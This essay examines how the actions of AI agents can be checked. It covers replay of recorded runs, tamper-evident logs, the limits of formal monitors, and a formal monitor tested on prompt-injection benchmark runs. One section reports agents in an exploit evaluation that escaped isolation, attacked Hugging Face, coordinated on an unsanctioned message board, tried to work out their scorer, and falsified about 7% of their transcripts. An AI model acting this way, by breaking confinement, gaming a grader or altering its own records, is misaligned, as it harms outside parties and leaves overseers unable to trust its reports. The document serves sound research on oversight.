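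A rerun that succeeds can be equally misleading. In one task, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The original run failed because they never obtained the weather data. In a rerun, they gave the accepted answer of 30% but said they had relied on general historical patterns. The benchmark counted this as a success, although the agents still lacked the data.

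### How much of a run repeats

How repeatable an agent looks depends on what one compares. *Replayable Financial Agents* analysed 2,957 runs on two invented financial tasks, one on suspicious transactions and one on data errors. Each configuration ran every case three or eight times. For some of the configurations, the table gives the percentage of cases in which all runs agreed.

| Model and task | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same sequence of tools |
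|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, transactions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, transactions | 86 | 100 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, transactions | 82 | 100 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, data errors | 84 | 56 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4, data errors | 64 | 36 | 20 |

Qwen and GPT-OSS ran on local machines with temperature zero and a fixed seed. GPT-OSS changed its decision in 14% of the transaction cases. Qwen repeated everything on that task but changed its decision in 6% of the data-error cases. These settings therefore can't guarantee repetition. The Claude results don't test the settings, because the requests omitted the temperature. The logs recorded it as zero, so anyone relying on them would misunderstand the experiment.

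When the data error was a negative trade price, Claude Sonnet 4 decided to quarantine the record in all three runs, but it called the tool for alerting a human in only one. Comparing only the decisions would miss this difference. In three cases, GPT-OSS called the same tools in the same order but reached different decisions.

Even the figures for decisions need care. When the experiment's software couldn't find a valid decision in the model's output, it entered a default one, and the logs don't distinguish these defaults from real choices. The number of runs matters too. If an agent gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the chance that k independent runs all agree is

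0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

This comes to 73% for three runs and 43% for eight, so the models that ran eight times faced a harder test than the Claude models, which ran three times.

### Conditions for replaying recorded responses

Recorded-response replay avoids the model's variability by not calling the model. Luan and colleagues built a system called SymTrace that records every exchange between a team of agents and its models and tools. To replay a run, SymTrace restarts the team's code and compares each new request with the recorded one. It returns the stored response if they match and stops if they don't. The guarantee depends on four conditions:

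1. The task, starting state, code and configuration are the same as in the original run.
2. The system's own code always does the same thing when it has the same state, input and response.
3. The record contains every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the system's state.
4. Replay returns a stored response only after checking the position and content of the request. It also compares each reconstructed step with the original by means of a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content.

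The fourth condition can be met by writing the software properly. The third is much harder to establish, because someone who has only the record can't list everything missing from it.

Luan and colleagues tested SymTrace on 536 failed runs. They replayed each run up to the step where the failure began, then let the agents continue live. The same failure recurred in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% when they reran the whole task. SymTrace reconstructed the recorded steps exactly every time, so the remaining variation arose after the agents went live or came from some errors by the LLM judge that decided whether two failures were the same. Most replays covered only two or three steps. When at least nine recorded steps were available, the advantage over a full rerun grew to 26 percentage points.

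Replaying a stored confirmation doesn't repeat the action it confirms. If the company replays the invoice agent's run, the replay returns the old payment confirmation and, correctly, no money moves. But if the agent then continues live in a test system and checks the ledger, the payment won't be there, so the agent faces a situation that never occurred in the original run. Luan and colleagues exclude such cases from their guarantee unless someone resets, isolates or restores the outside system.

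*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, software that reconstructs an agent's state from a log of events and lets users choose between two replay modes. Permissive mode uses the stored response wherever a request matches the log and makes a new call where it doesn't, such as after someone edits a prompt. Strict mode runs the code again, compares each new event with the recorded one and reports the first difference. A routine that reads the computer's clock would pass in permissive mode but fail in strict mode. Nakajima calls a successful strict replay "a proof that the run is reproducible", but he means reproducible from the log and says explicitly that a live run isn't. Strict mode is better for settling a dispute, because a permissive replay can mix recorded and new responses.

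A replay that makes no live model calls can still depend on live tools. *NovaFabric* has four replay modes (exact, mocked, semantic and forensic), each with its own stated guarantee. Forensic replay reconstructs a run from a sealed record, and mocked replay runs the code with stored model responses. In ten test scenarios, mocked replay never called a live model, but only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to the end, because the software didn't yet supply stored tool responses.

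### A theorem and its assumptions

The strongest formal claim about replay comes from Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*. They represent a run as a triple (C, T, R):

- C is a contract that specifies what the agent may do and for how long.
- T is a signed record of events.
- R is the replay context, which includes software versions, tool descriptions, random seeds and captured inputs from outside.

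A validator first checks that the three parts are well formed. It then tests whether the run began with a valid authorisation, every action with an effect had approval, denied actions had no effect, the events are intact and in order, and the declared inputs match R. The validator only reads the record, so this is re-checking.

The replay theorem applies to runs that pass. If the software that executes the steps is deterministic, and every step declares all its inputs, then a replay produces the same final result and the same changes to stored data as the original. The proof goes through the events one at a time. Both runs start in the same state, and if their states match before an event, the same inputs must produce the same state after it. The intact, ordered record ensures that nobody has added, removed or rearranged events.

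Most of the difficulty lies in the assumption about declared inputs. Rhodes and Kang construct an example in which one step reads a hidden input. All five tests pass, yet the replay gives a different result, and the validator can't discover the hidden input from the trace. They divide the things a step depends on into three classes:

- **Deterministic dependencies**, which replay can simply compute again. The invoice agent's sum of three payments is an example.
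- **Dependencies that a snapshot can capture**, such as the register's reply. Replay uses the saved copy.
- **Uncaptured dependencies that can change**, such as an exchange rate that the code looks up without recording it. The theorem doesn't cover these.

A separate theorem limits how often the validator can accept a run that violates one of the system's guarantees. It assumes that the component that approves actions and the recorder are uncompromised. If the signatures and hashes are also secure, an attacker's chance of success is at most

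negligible term + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The three ε terms are the probabilities that an effect is missing from the trace, that a step has an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock runs backwards. They depend on how a company runs its systems, and better cryptography doesn't reduce any of them. Rhodes and Kang give no values for them.

### Replaying a wrong payment

Suppose the invoice agent does consult the register about the €1,200 invoice, but someone has entered the wrong account number there, so the money goes to a stranger. The company replays the run from its record. The agent's code receives the stored invoice, the register's stored reply and the model's stored decision to pay, and it produces the same request to send €1,200 to the same account. The replay software intercepts the request and returns the stored confirmation.

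The company now knows that the recorded responses are enough to produce the payment. It can also trace the account number from the register's reply to the payment request, so the vendor can't plausibly claim that the number came from somewhere else in the system. If the replay had produced a different request, the company would have had to look for a change in the code or an input missing from the record.

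But the replay doesn't show that the register was right. If the register listed a stranger's account number instead of the supplier's, the replay would return it just as reliably. Only evidence from elsewhere, such as a signed contract with the supplier's bank details, would expose the mistake.

A matching replay also doesn't show that the log is complete. A missing input that changed the payment should cause a mismatch. But the manager might have sent a warning through a channel that the agent didn't read and the recorder didn't cover. The replay would still match without the warning, because no recorded step depended on it.

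The replay also can't show why the model made its choice, because the model doesn't run during the replay. If the stored response includes an explanation, the replay repeats it without testing it. The company could test what the choice depends on by changing the register's reply and letting a live model continue from that point many times. ActiveGraph supports such experiments because it can branch a run at any event and reuse the recorded responses up to that event. If the agent always pays whatever account the register supplies, the lookup probably determined the payment. This is evidence of how the model behaves in such situations, but it doesn't show what process led to the original decision.

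### An unaltered record can be false

Software can make a log tamper-evident by storing in each event a hash of the previous event. If someone later changes the account number in the register's reply, that event's hash no longer matches the copy in the next event. A signature prevents the person from hiding the change by recalculating all the hashes. NovaFabric detected all three kinds of tampering that its developer tested.

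These methods detect changes made to a record after its creation. If the register's reply was false when it arrived, the hash shows only that the false number hasn't changed since it was recorded. *NovaFabric* acknowledges a more serious limit, that anyone with the signing key can sign an invented record and no later check will detect it. In the dispute over the invoice agent, the company probably controls both the recorder and the key, so the vendor has a reason to object. Receipts from other parties would help. *NovaFabric* cites a design called Notarized Agents, in which the services an agent calls sign records of the calls they receive.

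A tamper-evident log may still have gaps. NovaFabric captured every expected model call, but its records were only 65% complete when measured against all the kinds of evidence each test scenario was supposed to produce. It is also designed to drop events when local storage fills up, because its developer decided recording should never delay the agent.

Rhodes and Kang make the opposite choice. Only one component has the credentials to change anything, and before each change it must wait for the recorder to confirm that the event is logged. If nobody else obtains the credentials, every payment that goes through will be in the log. The log might still contain a payment that never went through, since the system could crash between the recorder's confirmation and the payment.

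Records can also lose information without any attempt to deceive. In the experiments behind *Replayable Financial Agents*, the software rewrote the logs of cases where the decision had changed between runs and left the tool outputs empty. Readers would most want to see the tool outputs in those cases.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well they can exploit software vulnerabilities, and had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. OpenAI and the research organisation METR both published reports in August. The case is a good test of what records can prove because the agents left many records and altered some of them.

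According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation but advised that the evaluation could continue. A second alert, on 5 July, led OpenAI to shut down a compromised internal system, and cyber evaluations resumed two days later. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

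OpenAI made the connection only after another alert on 19 July, which concerned its own systems and at first had no known link to Hugging Face. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. It had also found an OpenAI server name and the same storage account in its own investigation.

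The evidence for this is strong even without rerunning an agent, because two companies investigated separately and found the same details. The credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, since the agents found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too.

Estimates of the attack's scale come from counting records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that agents posted to an unsanctioned message board, and about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

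The figure of 700 is less certain than the number of messages. A program can count stored messages, but deciding whether an agent took part in the attack requires interpreting its messages or transcript. METR had too much material to read by hand, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

Motive is even harder to establish. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that served as proof of success, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

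This explanation fits the messages and the agents' written reasoning better than a simple search for answers does. It is still an inference, because a model's written reasoning isn't a direct record of what caused its actions, and the 700 agents may not all have had the same aim. Replaying the run with recorded responses would only reproduce the same reasoning.

The agents' belief about the scorer also gave them a reason to tamper with their own transcripts. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained false entries, in which the command shown wasn't the command that ran. All the cases it saw were small. But a deterministic check on such a transcript would give the same wrong result every time, and a hash computed after the false entry would show only that nobody had altered the transcript since. Detecting the substitution requires a record the agent couldn't change.

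A full replay of the attack would also be difficult. METR's data are missing a small fraction of the agents' communications, so Luan and colleagues' third condition is not met for any agent that acted on one of the missing messages. OpenAI has kept the main model in restricted storage and could in principle run it again, but the agents in a new run would exchange different messages at different times.

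The two reports don't confirm each other on every point. OpenAI chose the period that METR investigated, and nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed date from 7 July or later. METR didn't investigate the earlier incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or how OpenAI conducted its inquiry. It also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so it did not confirm OpenAI's account of the discovery and attribution. METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

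METR doesn't know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July. OpenAI doesn't name the outside storage service, so readers can't ask it for its records. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting agents' use of other people's Hugging Face credentials in May to the July attack, but the strength of that statement depends on how complete the May records are.

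## Which faults can be formally specified and checked

If the invoice agent's record is complete and unaltered, whether a program can find a fault in it depends largely on the form of the requirement. For some requirements, however carefully written, no finite record can show a violation.

### Violations that show in a finite stretch of trace

Computer scientists often define a requirement on a system's behaviour as a set of executions, namely those that meet it. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat every execution as an infinite sequence of states. If a program stops, they repeat its last state forever. A requirement P is a safety property if every execution that breaks it has a finite opening part after which nothing can put matters right:

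if σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β

Here σ is an execution, σᵢ is its first i states, β is any infinite continuation, and ∉ means "is not in".

A rule can be a "safety" property in this sense whether or not breaking it causes harm. The rule that the manager must approve every payment beforehand is a safety property because, once the agent has paid the €850 invoice without approval, no later event can change the order. A rule that the agent's emails never contain a semicolon is also a safety property.

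A monitor can report that the agent has broken such a rule. While the agent is still working, the monitor can't report that the agent has kept the rule, because the next payment might break it. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) explains that the only possible verdicts are negative and inconclusive.

Once a run is over, a program can determine whether the agent kept the rule in that run. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) distinguishes the trace of a completed run from a finite observation of behaviour that continues. An agent that pays three invoices and stops produces a completed trace. Rules that require something to happen "eventually" are therefore difficult to check mainly when an agent keeps running, such as one that handles invoices as they arrive.

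### Requirements that something must eventually happen

Suppose suppliers send queries about late payments, and the agent must eventually answer each one. After three weeks of silence, it could still answer tomorrow. Alpern and Schneider call a requirement of this kind a liveness property, which means that every finite partial execution α has some continuation β that meets it:

for every α, there is a β such that αβ ∈ P

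*Reactive Safety* (2011) points out that a finite trace can never conclusively show a violation of a liveness property, because the trace could always continue in a way that satisfies the property.

A finite trace can at least confirm some liveness properties. If the agent must send an annual summary at some point, the trace settles the matter as soon as the agent sends it. The requirement to answer every query is harder. Amjad and colleagues analyse the general form, "every request is eventually acknowledged":

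□(r → ◇a)

Here r is a request, a is an acknowledgement, and ◇ means "now or at some later point". Any finite trace can be followed forever by only requests, which violates the requirement, or by only acknowledgements, which satisfies it. No finite trace can therefore settle whether the requirement holds, and Amjad and colleagues conclude that no runtime monitor is ever useful for this property.

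The table gives four requirements on an agent that keeps running.

| Requirement | Can a finite trace show a violation? | Can a finite trace show that the agent has met it for good? |
|---|---|---|
| A manager approves every payment beforehand | Yes | No |
| The agent sends an annual summary at some point | No | Yes |
| The agent does nothing but test the bank connection until a test succeeds, and one does succeed | Yes | Yes |
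| The agent eventually answers every query | No | No |

Researchers disagree about which requirements count as "monitorable". Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, requires that a verdict remain possible at every point an observer might reach. Under a weaker definition that Amjad and colleagues discuss, one conclusive trace is enough. A contrived example is the requirement that an agent either consults the register in its second step or keeps returning to it forever. Consulting the register in the second step meets the requirement, but if the agent does anything else in that step, no later observation can produce a verdict. The requirement is monitorable under the weaker definition but not under Bollig's, so calling a rule monitorable may guarantee very little.

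*Towards Partial Monitoring* notes that a model of how the system behaves can also change which properties are monitorable. If the company knows that its agent never returns to a query after marking it closed, it can conclude that a query closed without an answer will never get one.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "Pay every approved invoice and no others" forbids unapproved payments, which is a safety property, and demands that approved invoices eventually get paid, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The proof is short:

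1. Let P̄ contain every execution whose finite opening parts could all still be continued in a way that meets P. This is a safety property.
2. Let L contain every execution that meets P, along with every execution outside P̄.
3. An execution that lies in both P̄ and L must meet P, so the intersection of the two is P.
4. L is a liveness property. If an opening part can still lead to P, it has a continuation in P and therefore in L. If it can't, every continuation lies outside P̄ and therefore also in L.

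This explains part of the trouble with the invoice agent's slow drift. Each time the agent holds a payment for one more day, it could still pay later, and the delays could continue forever. A monitor for the safety half of the rule would catch every unapproved payment but never flag the delays.

### What a deadline changes

The company can instead require an answer within three days:

□(query → ◇≤3 days answer)

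If a rule requires an answer within three days and none comes, the violation is final. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) covers this form of rule, known as bounded response. The time limit ensures that the check always terminates, and the monitor can report a violation if no response came. A rule that the agent must pay within ten days of approval would likewise catch a drift in payment times once a payment took eleven days.

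This works only if the monitor can tell that time has passed. *On the decidability and complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over finite words* calls such rules safety properties "relative to the divergence of time", meaning that the clock must keep advancing. Bollig describes monitors that change state only when they read a new event. If the agent stops producing events before the deadline, such a monitor raises no alarm. The company therefore needs a timer or a regular clock event in the trace.

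A deadline also replaces the original requirement with a different one. An agent that answers after four days breaks the new rule even if the supplier was content to wait. An agent that replies "we are looking into it" within a minute may satisfy the rule without helping anyone. If the agent's payment time drifts from two days to nine, a ten-day limit does not detect the change.

### Requirements on several runs

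Some requirements can't be judged from a single execution. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a requirement on the whole set of a system's possible executions. One of its examples is noninterference, a confidentiality rule under which the commands of users with access to secrets must not affect what other users see. Judging an execution under this rule requires knowing what the system does when those commands are absent.

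Suppose the company requires its agent to treat similar suppliers the same way. Two similar suppliers send similar invoices on the same day, and the agent pays one after two days and the other after nine. Both payments meet the ten-day deadline, so the violation shows only when the two traces are compared. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement k-safety if every violation can be shown with at most k finite traces and nothing can then undo it. Equal treatment of each pair of similar suppliers is therefore 2-safety.

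A k-safety requirement on one system is provably equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of that system running side by side. When k is 2, checking recorded runs means comparing every pair. A thousand runs give 499,500 pairs, which a computer can easily compare. It is harder to decide which suppliers are alike and how large a difference is too large.

The two traces establish that the agent treated these suppliers differently, but the difference may come from randomness in the agent's output. To show that a supplier's name affected its treatment, the company would have to run the agent many times with the names swapped and compare how often each treatment occurred. The result would be statistical evidence, even if a deterministic program did the counting.

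Clarkson and Schneider consider a limit on a system's mean response time over all its executions. No finite set of observations can show that the system breaks this limit, because enough quick responses in further executions could bring the mean below it. A company can still calculate last quarter's average exactly, because those runs are a fixed set. Clarkson and Schneider point out that a cap on the response time in each execution is a safety property, though it is stricter than a limit on the mean.

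*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) includes robustness among the requirements that involve comparing executions. For example, checking whether a reworded invoice would have led the invoice agent to pay a different account requires comparing a run on the original invoice with a run on the reworded one. Ordinary logs may not contain a suitable pair of runs, in which case someone has to create one.

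### Rules that a program can apply

Some safety properties can't be checked by a program as written. "Never send a report that misleads the clerk" is a safety property, because the agent can't unsend a report, but a program can't apply the rule until someone defines "misleads" in terms of things that appear in the trace. Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety property doesn't require this, because its only restriction on the forbidden event is that it must happen at an identifiable point.

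Even an established practice may have no formal specification. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 works relevant to formal methods in fact-checking. None formally specified how to put a claim into checkable form or how to correct a published verdict, although professional fact-checkers do both.

The company could replace its rule about misleading reports with one that a program can check, such as "every report lists every requested invoice and its status". The invoice agent's report would break this rule because it omits the €430 invoice. The new rule would also forbid some reports that don't mislead the clerk, such as one that omits an unpaid invoice the clerk already knows about. It would still miss some misleading reports, because an agent could list every invoice and describe one of them deceptively.

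### What undecidability rules out

Rice's theorem concerns what programs do, as opposed to how they are written. It shows that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given behavioral property, unless all programs have that property or none do. People sometimes cite the theorem as a reason to doubt that formal methods can work for AI.

No tool can decide, for every program, whether it will ever pay an invoice without approval. For any program Q that makes no payments, we can write a new program that runs Q and then pays an unapproved invoice. The new program makes this payment if and only if Q finishes, so a tool that could predict the payment could also determine whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide this for every program, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

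One can still prove that a particular program never makes an unapproved payment, especially if its developers wrote it with such a proof in mind. One can also build tools that sometimes give no answer, as the analyser Eva did with some of the Android warnings.

Checking a recorded run is easier still. The trace is finite, so the approval check always finishes, and it doesn't require predicting what the agent would do in other runs.

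Undecidability can return if the record contains a program. Suppose the agent installs a script, and a rule forbids scripts that could ever delete the ledger. Even if the trace includes every line of the script, applying the rule means predicting everything the script might do. A rule against scripts that contain certain commands is easy to check, but it blocks some harmless scripts and misses some dangerous ones. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) also discusses computability, citing an argument by Kim and Viswanathan that only recursively enumerable safety properties are monitorable.

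Bollig presents a proof that no procedure can decide, for every requirement written as a timed automaton (a state machine with clocks), whether the requirement is monitorable. A company with a dozen timed rules can still try to work out the answer for each one. For ordinary temporal formulas without clocks, there is a procedure that decides monitorability in every case.

### When two worlds produce the same record

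Even if computers could decide everything, a program that reads only the trace could not reliably detect faults that depend on facts outside it. The wrong entry in the register is an example. The trace can be the same whether the account number is correct or belongs to a stranger, so the program must give the same verdict in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves results of this kind for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a training method in which a program called a verifier grades a model's responses. The verifier might run a model's code against a set of tests. It accepts some wrong responses, such as code that passes the tests but fails on other inputs. The paper assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response.

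They then imagine a monitor that sees the entire training record, including the prompts, the responses, the verifier's grades and even the model's parameters. Compare a world in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are wrong. The verifier gives the same grades in both, so training proceeds in the same way and any given record is equally probable in both. For every monitor, it follows that

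P(alarm | some accepted responses are wrong) = P(alarm | all accepted responses are correct)

The monitor's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, so its alarms carry no information about which world it is in.

Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't identify them. Suppose a monitor labels a given response correct with probability p. It errs with probability p if the response is wrong and 1 − p if it is correct, so in at least one of these cases its error probability is one half or more. Moya and colleagues also show that no method of adjusting the training from this record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct responses, because the same record can fit two possible worlds in which the correct and wrong responses are swapped.

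These proofs apply to learned detectors as well as deterministic checks, because both compute a verdict from the record. Even an anomaly detector fitted to a million earlier payments gives the same trace the same score whether or not the register was right.

However, the proofs cover every possible division of accepted responses into right and wrong, including absurd ones. If the verifier accepts "4" as the answer to 2 + 2, its grades are still compatible with 4 being wrong. A monitor that can do arithmetic can rule that out, because its knowledge of arithmetic, whether from a rule or from trained parameters, is information that the verifier's grades don't contain. An LLM judge that works through a coding task may therefore find errors that the tests missed, without contradicting the theorem.

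Learned detectors may have an advantage here, because they can pick up patterns in training that nobody has written down as rules. A detector might have learned that an account is more often wrong when it is in a country where the supplier has no office, and so do better than chance over many payments. But it can't distinguish two cases with identical traces, and patterns in other payments don't establish what happened in a particular one.

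Only information that differs between the two worlds can tell them apart. Moya and colleagues use audits, which reveal whether particular responses are correct. Each audit rules out every world inconsistent with its result. In their experiments, including one with a language model, auditing only some of the responses led to fewer accepted errors and more accepted correct responses. For the invoice agent, the company might call the supplier on a number from the signed contract. That would settle the question for that supplier, but to draw conclusions about the rest of the register, the company would need more audits or a reason to think the entries are related.

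An observer who can't see a fault directly can sometimes detect it by waiting. Bollig gives an example of a system where runs with and without the fault look the same forever, so no observer can ever diagnose it. In another of Bollig's examples, the fault always leads to a visible change, but the delay can be any length. The wrong register entry may be like this second case. The unpaid supplier will probably complain sooner or later, and the complaint will reveal the error, but nobody can say how long the company must wait before silence is good evidence that the account was right.

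### A verified detector and its assumption

If a fault can be defined precisely, people can prove more about a detector than tests could show. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) studies agents that share memory and tools. Khan uses "anomaly" as database researchers do, to mean a precisely defined kind of inconsistency, so these anomalies are faults regardless of how common they are.

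In one constructed example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile, another agent changes the date to 21 June. The first agent submits its booking for the 14th. Each component has worked as intended, but the booking contradicts the current plan. Khan calls this stale generation. A program can find it in the log by comparing what an agent read, what others wrote in the meantime, and when the agent committed its own changes, although people often cite such interactions between components as a reason for using learned detectors.

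Khan formally defined four such anomalies and used Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs, to verify a detector for each. The proofs show that the detectors flag every history that meets the definitions and no others. The proofs depend on two axioms and on the assumption that a standard locking mechanism behaves as described.

Khan also verified software that prevents some of the anomalies. In live tests with three families of models, there were 120 sessions in which agents could have acted on plans that a supervisor had retracted, and one such system prevented this in all of them. Preventing anomalies by making agents wait for each other's locks took 1.6 to 2.3 times the resources on some workloads, while checking for conflicts before committing added about 8% to the number of tokens on one workload. In deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, Khan reproduced a related fault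 in which one update silently erases another. This is good evidence that the definitions describe faults in real software. The results don't show how common the faults are. Stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three workloads, but Khan had designed the workloads with the lowest and highest rates to give extreme results.

The main assumption is that a language model's output is determined by its input. In practice, a model may produce different outputs after reading the same values. The detector for stale generation only compares recorded values, so it can't show whether the agent would have acted differently if it had read the new date. Khan accepts this objection. The assumption holds for systems that replay stored model responses, because the response is part of the record. For other systems, Khan claims only a weaker guarantee.

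### The dispute over provably safe AI

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want to prove much more than a detector's correctness. They have argued that mathematical proof is the way to keep powerful AI under control. In one arrangement that Omohundro favours, an untrusted AI produces a design or a program, together with a proof that this output meets a specification. People use the output only if a trusted program verifies the proof. Nobody has to trust the AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

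Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds are among the critics. Dickson objects that we have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry and biology. A proof about what an AI will do to people or their surroundings must start from a formal model of them, so a valid proof can have a false conclusion if the model is wrong.

Omohundro answered that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have formal models and design rules built on them. This reply is weaker than it seems because engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and often rely on measurements when they can't derive one level of description from another. Even a complete theory of particles wouldn't provide a usable model of how a supplier reacts to a late payment.

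Omohundro has a much better reply to the argument from undecidability. He says nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs, because people can design systems so that their safety can be verified. Rice's theorem does not rule out such designs.

Omohundro also described his aim more narrowly than some critics had understood it. He wants infrastructure that an AI can't break, meaning software without security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attack, and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. This doesn't require a proof that the AI itself will behave well, but a hostile AI might still act outside the protected infrastructure. Omohundro accepted that this could be a huge problem, and his long-term designs require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure.

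Much of the remaining disagreement concerns a program's effects on everything outside it. Developers can specify that a payment tool never runs without a valid approval. They would find it far harder to specify that the tool never triggers an unknown bug in a bank's software through a series of ordinary requests. Proving this would require a description of that software and of every other system the requests might reach.

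Omohundro expected AI systems to make proofs easy to produce, and agreed with experts in theorem proving who predicted that AI would reach PhD-level ability by 2026. Easier proofs would help most where people already know what to prove. Khan's verified detectors and Rhodes and Kang's replay theorem, both from 2026, are examples, but they concern the software around the model and don't prove anything about what the model will do.

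The dispute is easier to follow if one separates three claims that people make under the name of formal verification.

| Claim | What it covers | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is safe | Every output the model could give to any input | A formal definition of safe output and a way to analyse the whole network | The model never chooses to pay an account number from an email |
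| The surrounding software is correct | Every run, whatever the model outputs | A specification of the software, and true assumptions about hardware, credentials and people | The payment tool refuses every payment without an approval |
| A trace meets a rule | One recorded run | A rule that a program can apply, and a record of the relevant events | The manager approved the €850 invoice before the agent paid it |

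Dickson's objection applies most strongly to proofs that a model is safe, because a model's outputs can affect almost anything. It applies less to proofs about a payment tool, because the tool's developers control most of what they need to describe. A verified tool would have blocked the invoice agent's €850 payment, which a check of the trace can only report. But the tool would still have sent €1,200 to the account given in the email if the manager had approved the invoice without looking at the account number.

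## How much formal monitors catch on recorded agent runs

A rule that a program can apply may still miss most faults or flag many sound runs. In October 2026, Kekatos and colleagues, whose approval rule appeared earlier, measured both kinds of error by running a formal monitor over agent runs that other researchers had recorded and labelled.

### Five rules and three collections of runs

The runs came from three collections. AgentDojo contains runs of agents doing everyday tasks, such as banking and booking travel, with planted instructions meant to divert them. Each attack is labelled as successful or not. The main test used runs by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The agent faced an attack in 6,680 of these runs, and the attack succeeded in 1,931. Another 123 runs had no attack. STAC supplied its 483 attack chains, and R-Judge supplied 571 records of agent behaviour that its creators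 had labelled safe or unsafe.

The test had four steps:

1. A program reads the tool calls in a run and classifies each tool by words in its name, so that a tool with "delete" in its name counts as destructive.
2. It writes a log of the risky actions and approvals.
3. A monitor checks the log against five general rules.
4. The researchers compare the alarms with the collection's own labels.

Each of the five rules requires approval before one kind of action: destroying something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data to others, or changing a setting or operating a device. The test doesn't run any agents, so random variation in a model's output can't affect the results. It also can't show how an agent would react if a monitor blocked it.

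The monitor flagged 71.8% of the STAC chains and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks. It also flagged 36 of the 123 harmless AgentDojo runs, a false-alarm rate of 29.3% (95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). STAC has no harmless runs, so it provides no false-alarm rate. Across the 22 models whose undefended runs AgentDojo includes, the detection rate ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% and the false-alarm rate from 16.7% to 34.8%.

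The STAC attacks that the monitor missed ended in actions outside the five kinds, such as editing a spam rule or changing a calendar. Further rules could cover these. The monitor barely distinguished unsafe from safe records in R-Judge, flagging 23.6% of the unsafe ones and 16.3% of the safe ones. This is harder to fix because most of the unsafe records involve what a text says, such as private information or dangerous advice, which the five rules don't consider. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) combined checks on location, timing and text and stopped every attack, but only in simulated missions.

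### Approval rules without approvals

The AgentDojo traces contain no approvals, so "no earlier approval" is true of every action. The monitor therefore raises an alarm whenever the agent takes an action of a kind listed as risky. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a plain list of keywords would have given the same verdicts, so these results provide almost no evidence about temporal logic.

The four groups of AgentDojo tasks, called suites, show the consequences.

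| Suite | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In the banking suite, both the attacker and the user want the agent to send money, so the monitor flags nearly everything, including ordinary work. Travel tasks involve few actions of the listed kinds, so the monitor seldom flags either attacks or ordinary work.

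The detection rates may also overstate how well the monitor catches attacks. A run counts as detected if any rule raises an alarm at any point, but an agent under attack often carries out the user's own request too, and some alarms may concern that request. The early-warning rate may be too high for the same reason. In 52.4% of successful attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier, but an alarm about a payment the user had asked for would also count as early warning.

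The 36 harmless runs technically broke the rule, because the agent took a risky action without a recorded approval. They are false alarms because the users had asked for those actions at the outset and nobody had told the agents to check again. The monitor applied its specification correctly, but the specification was stricter than the tasks required.

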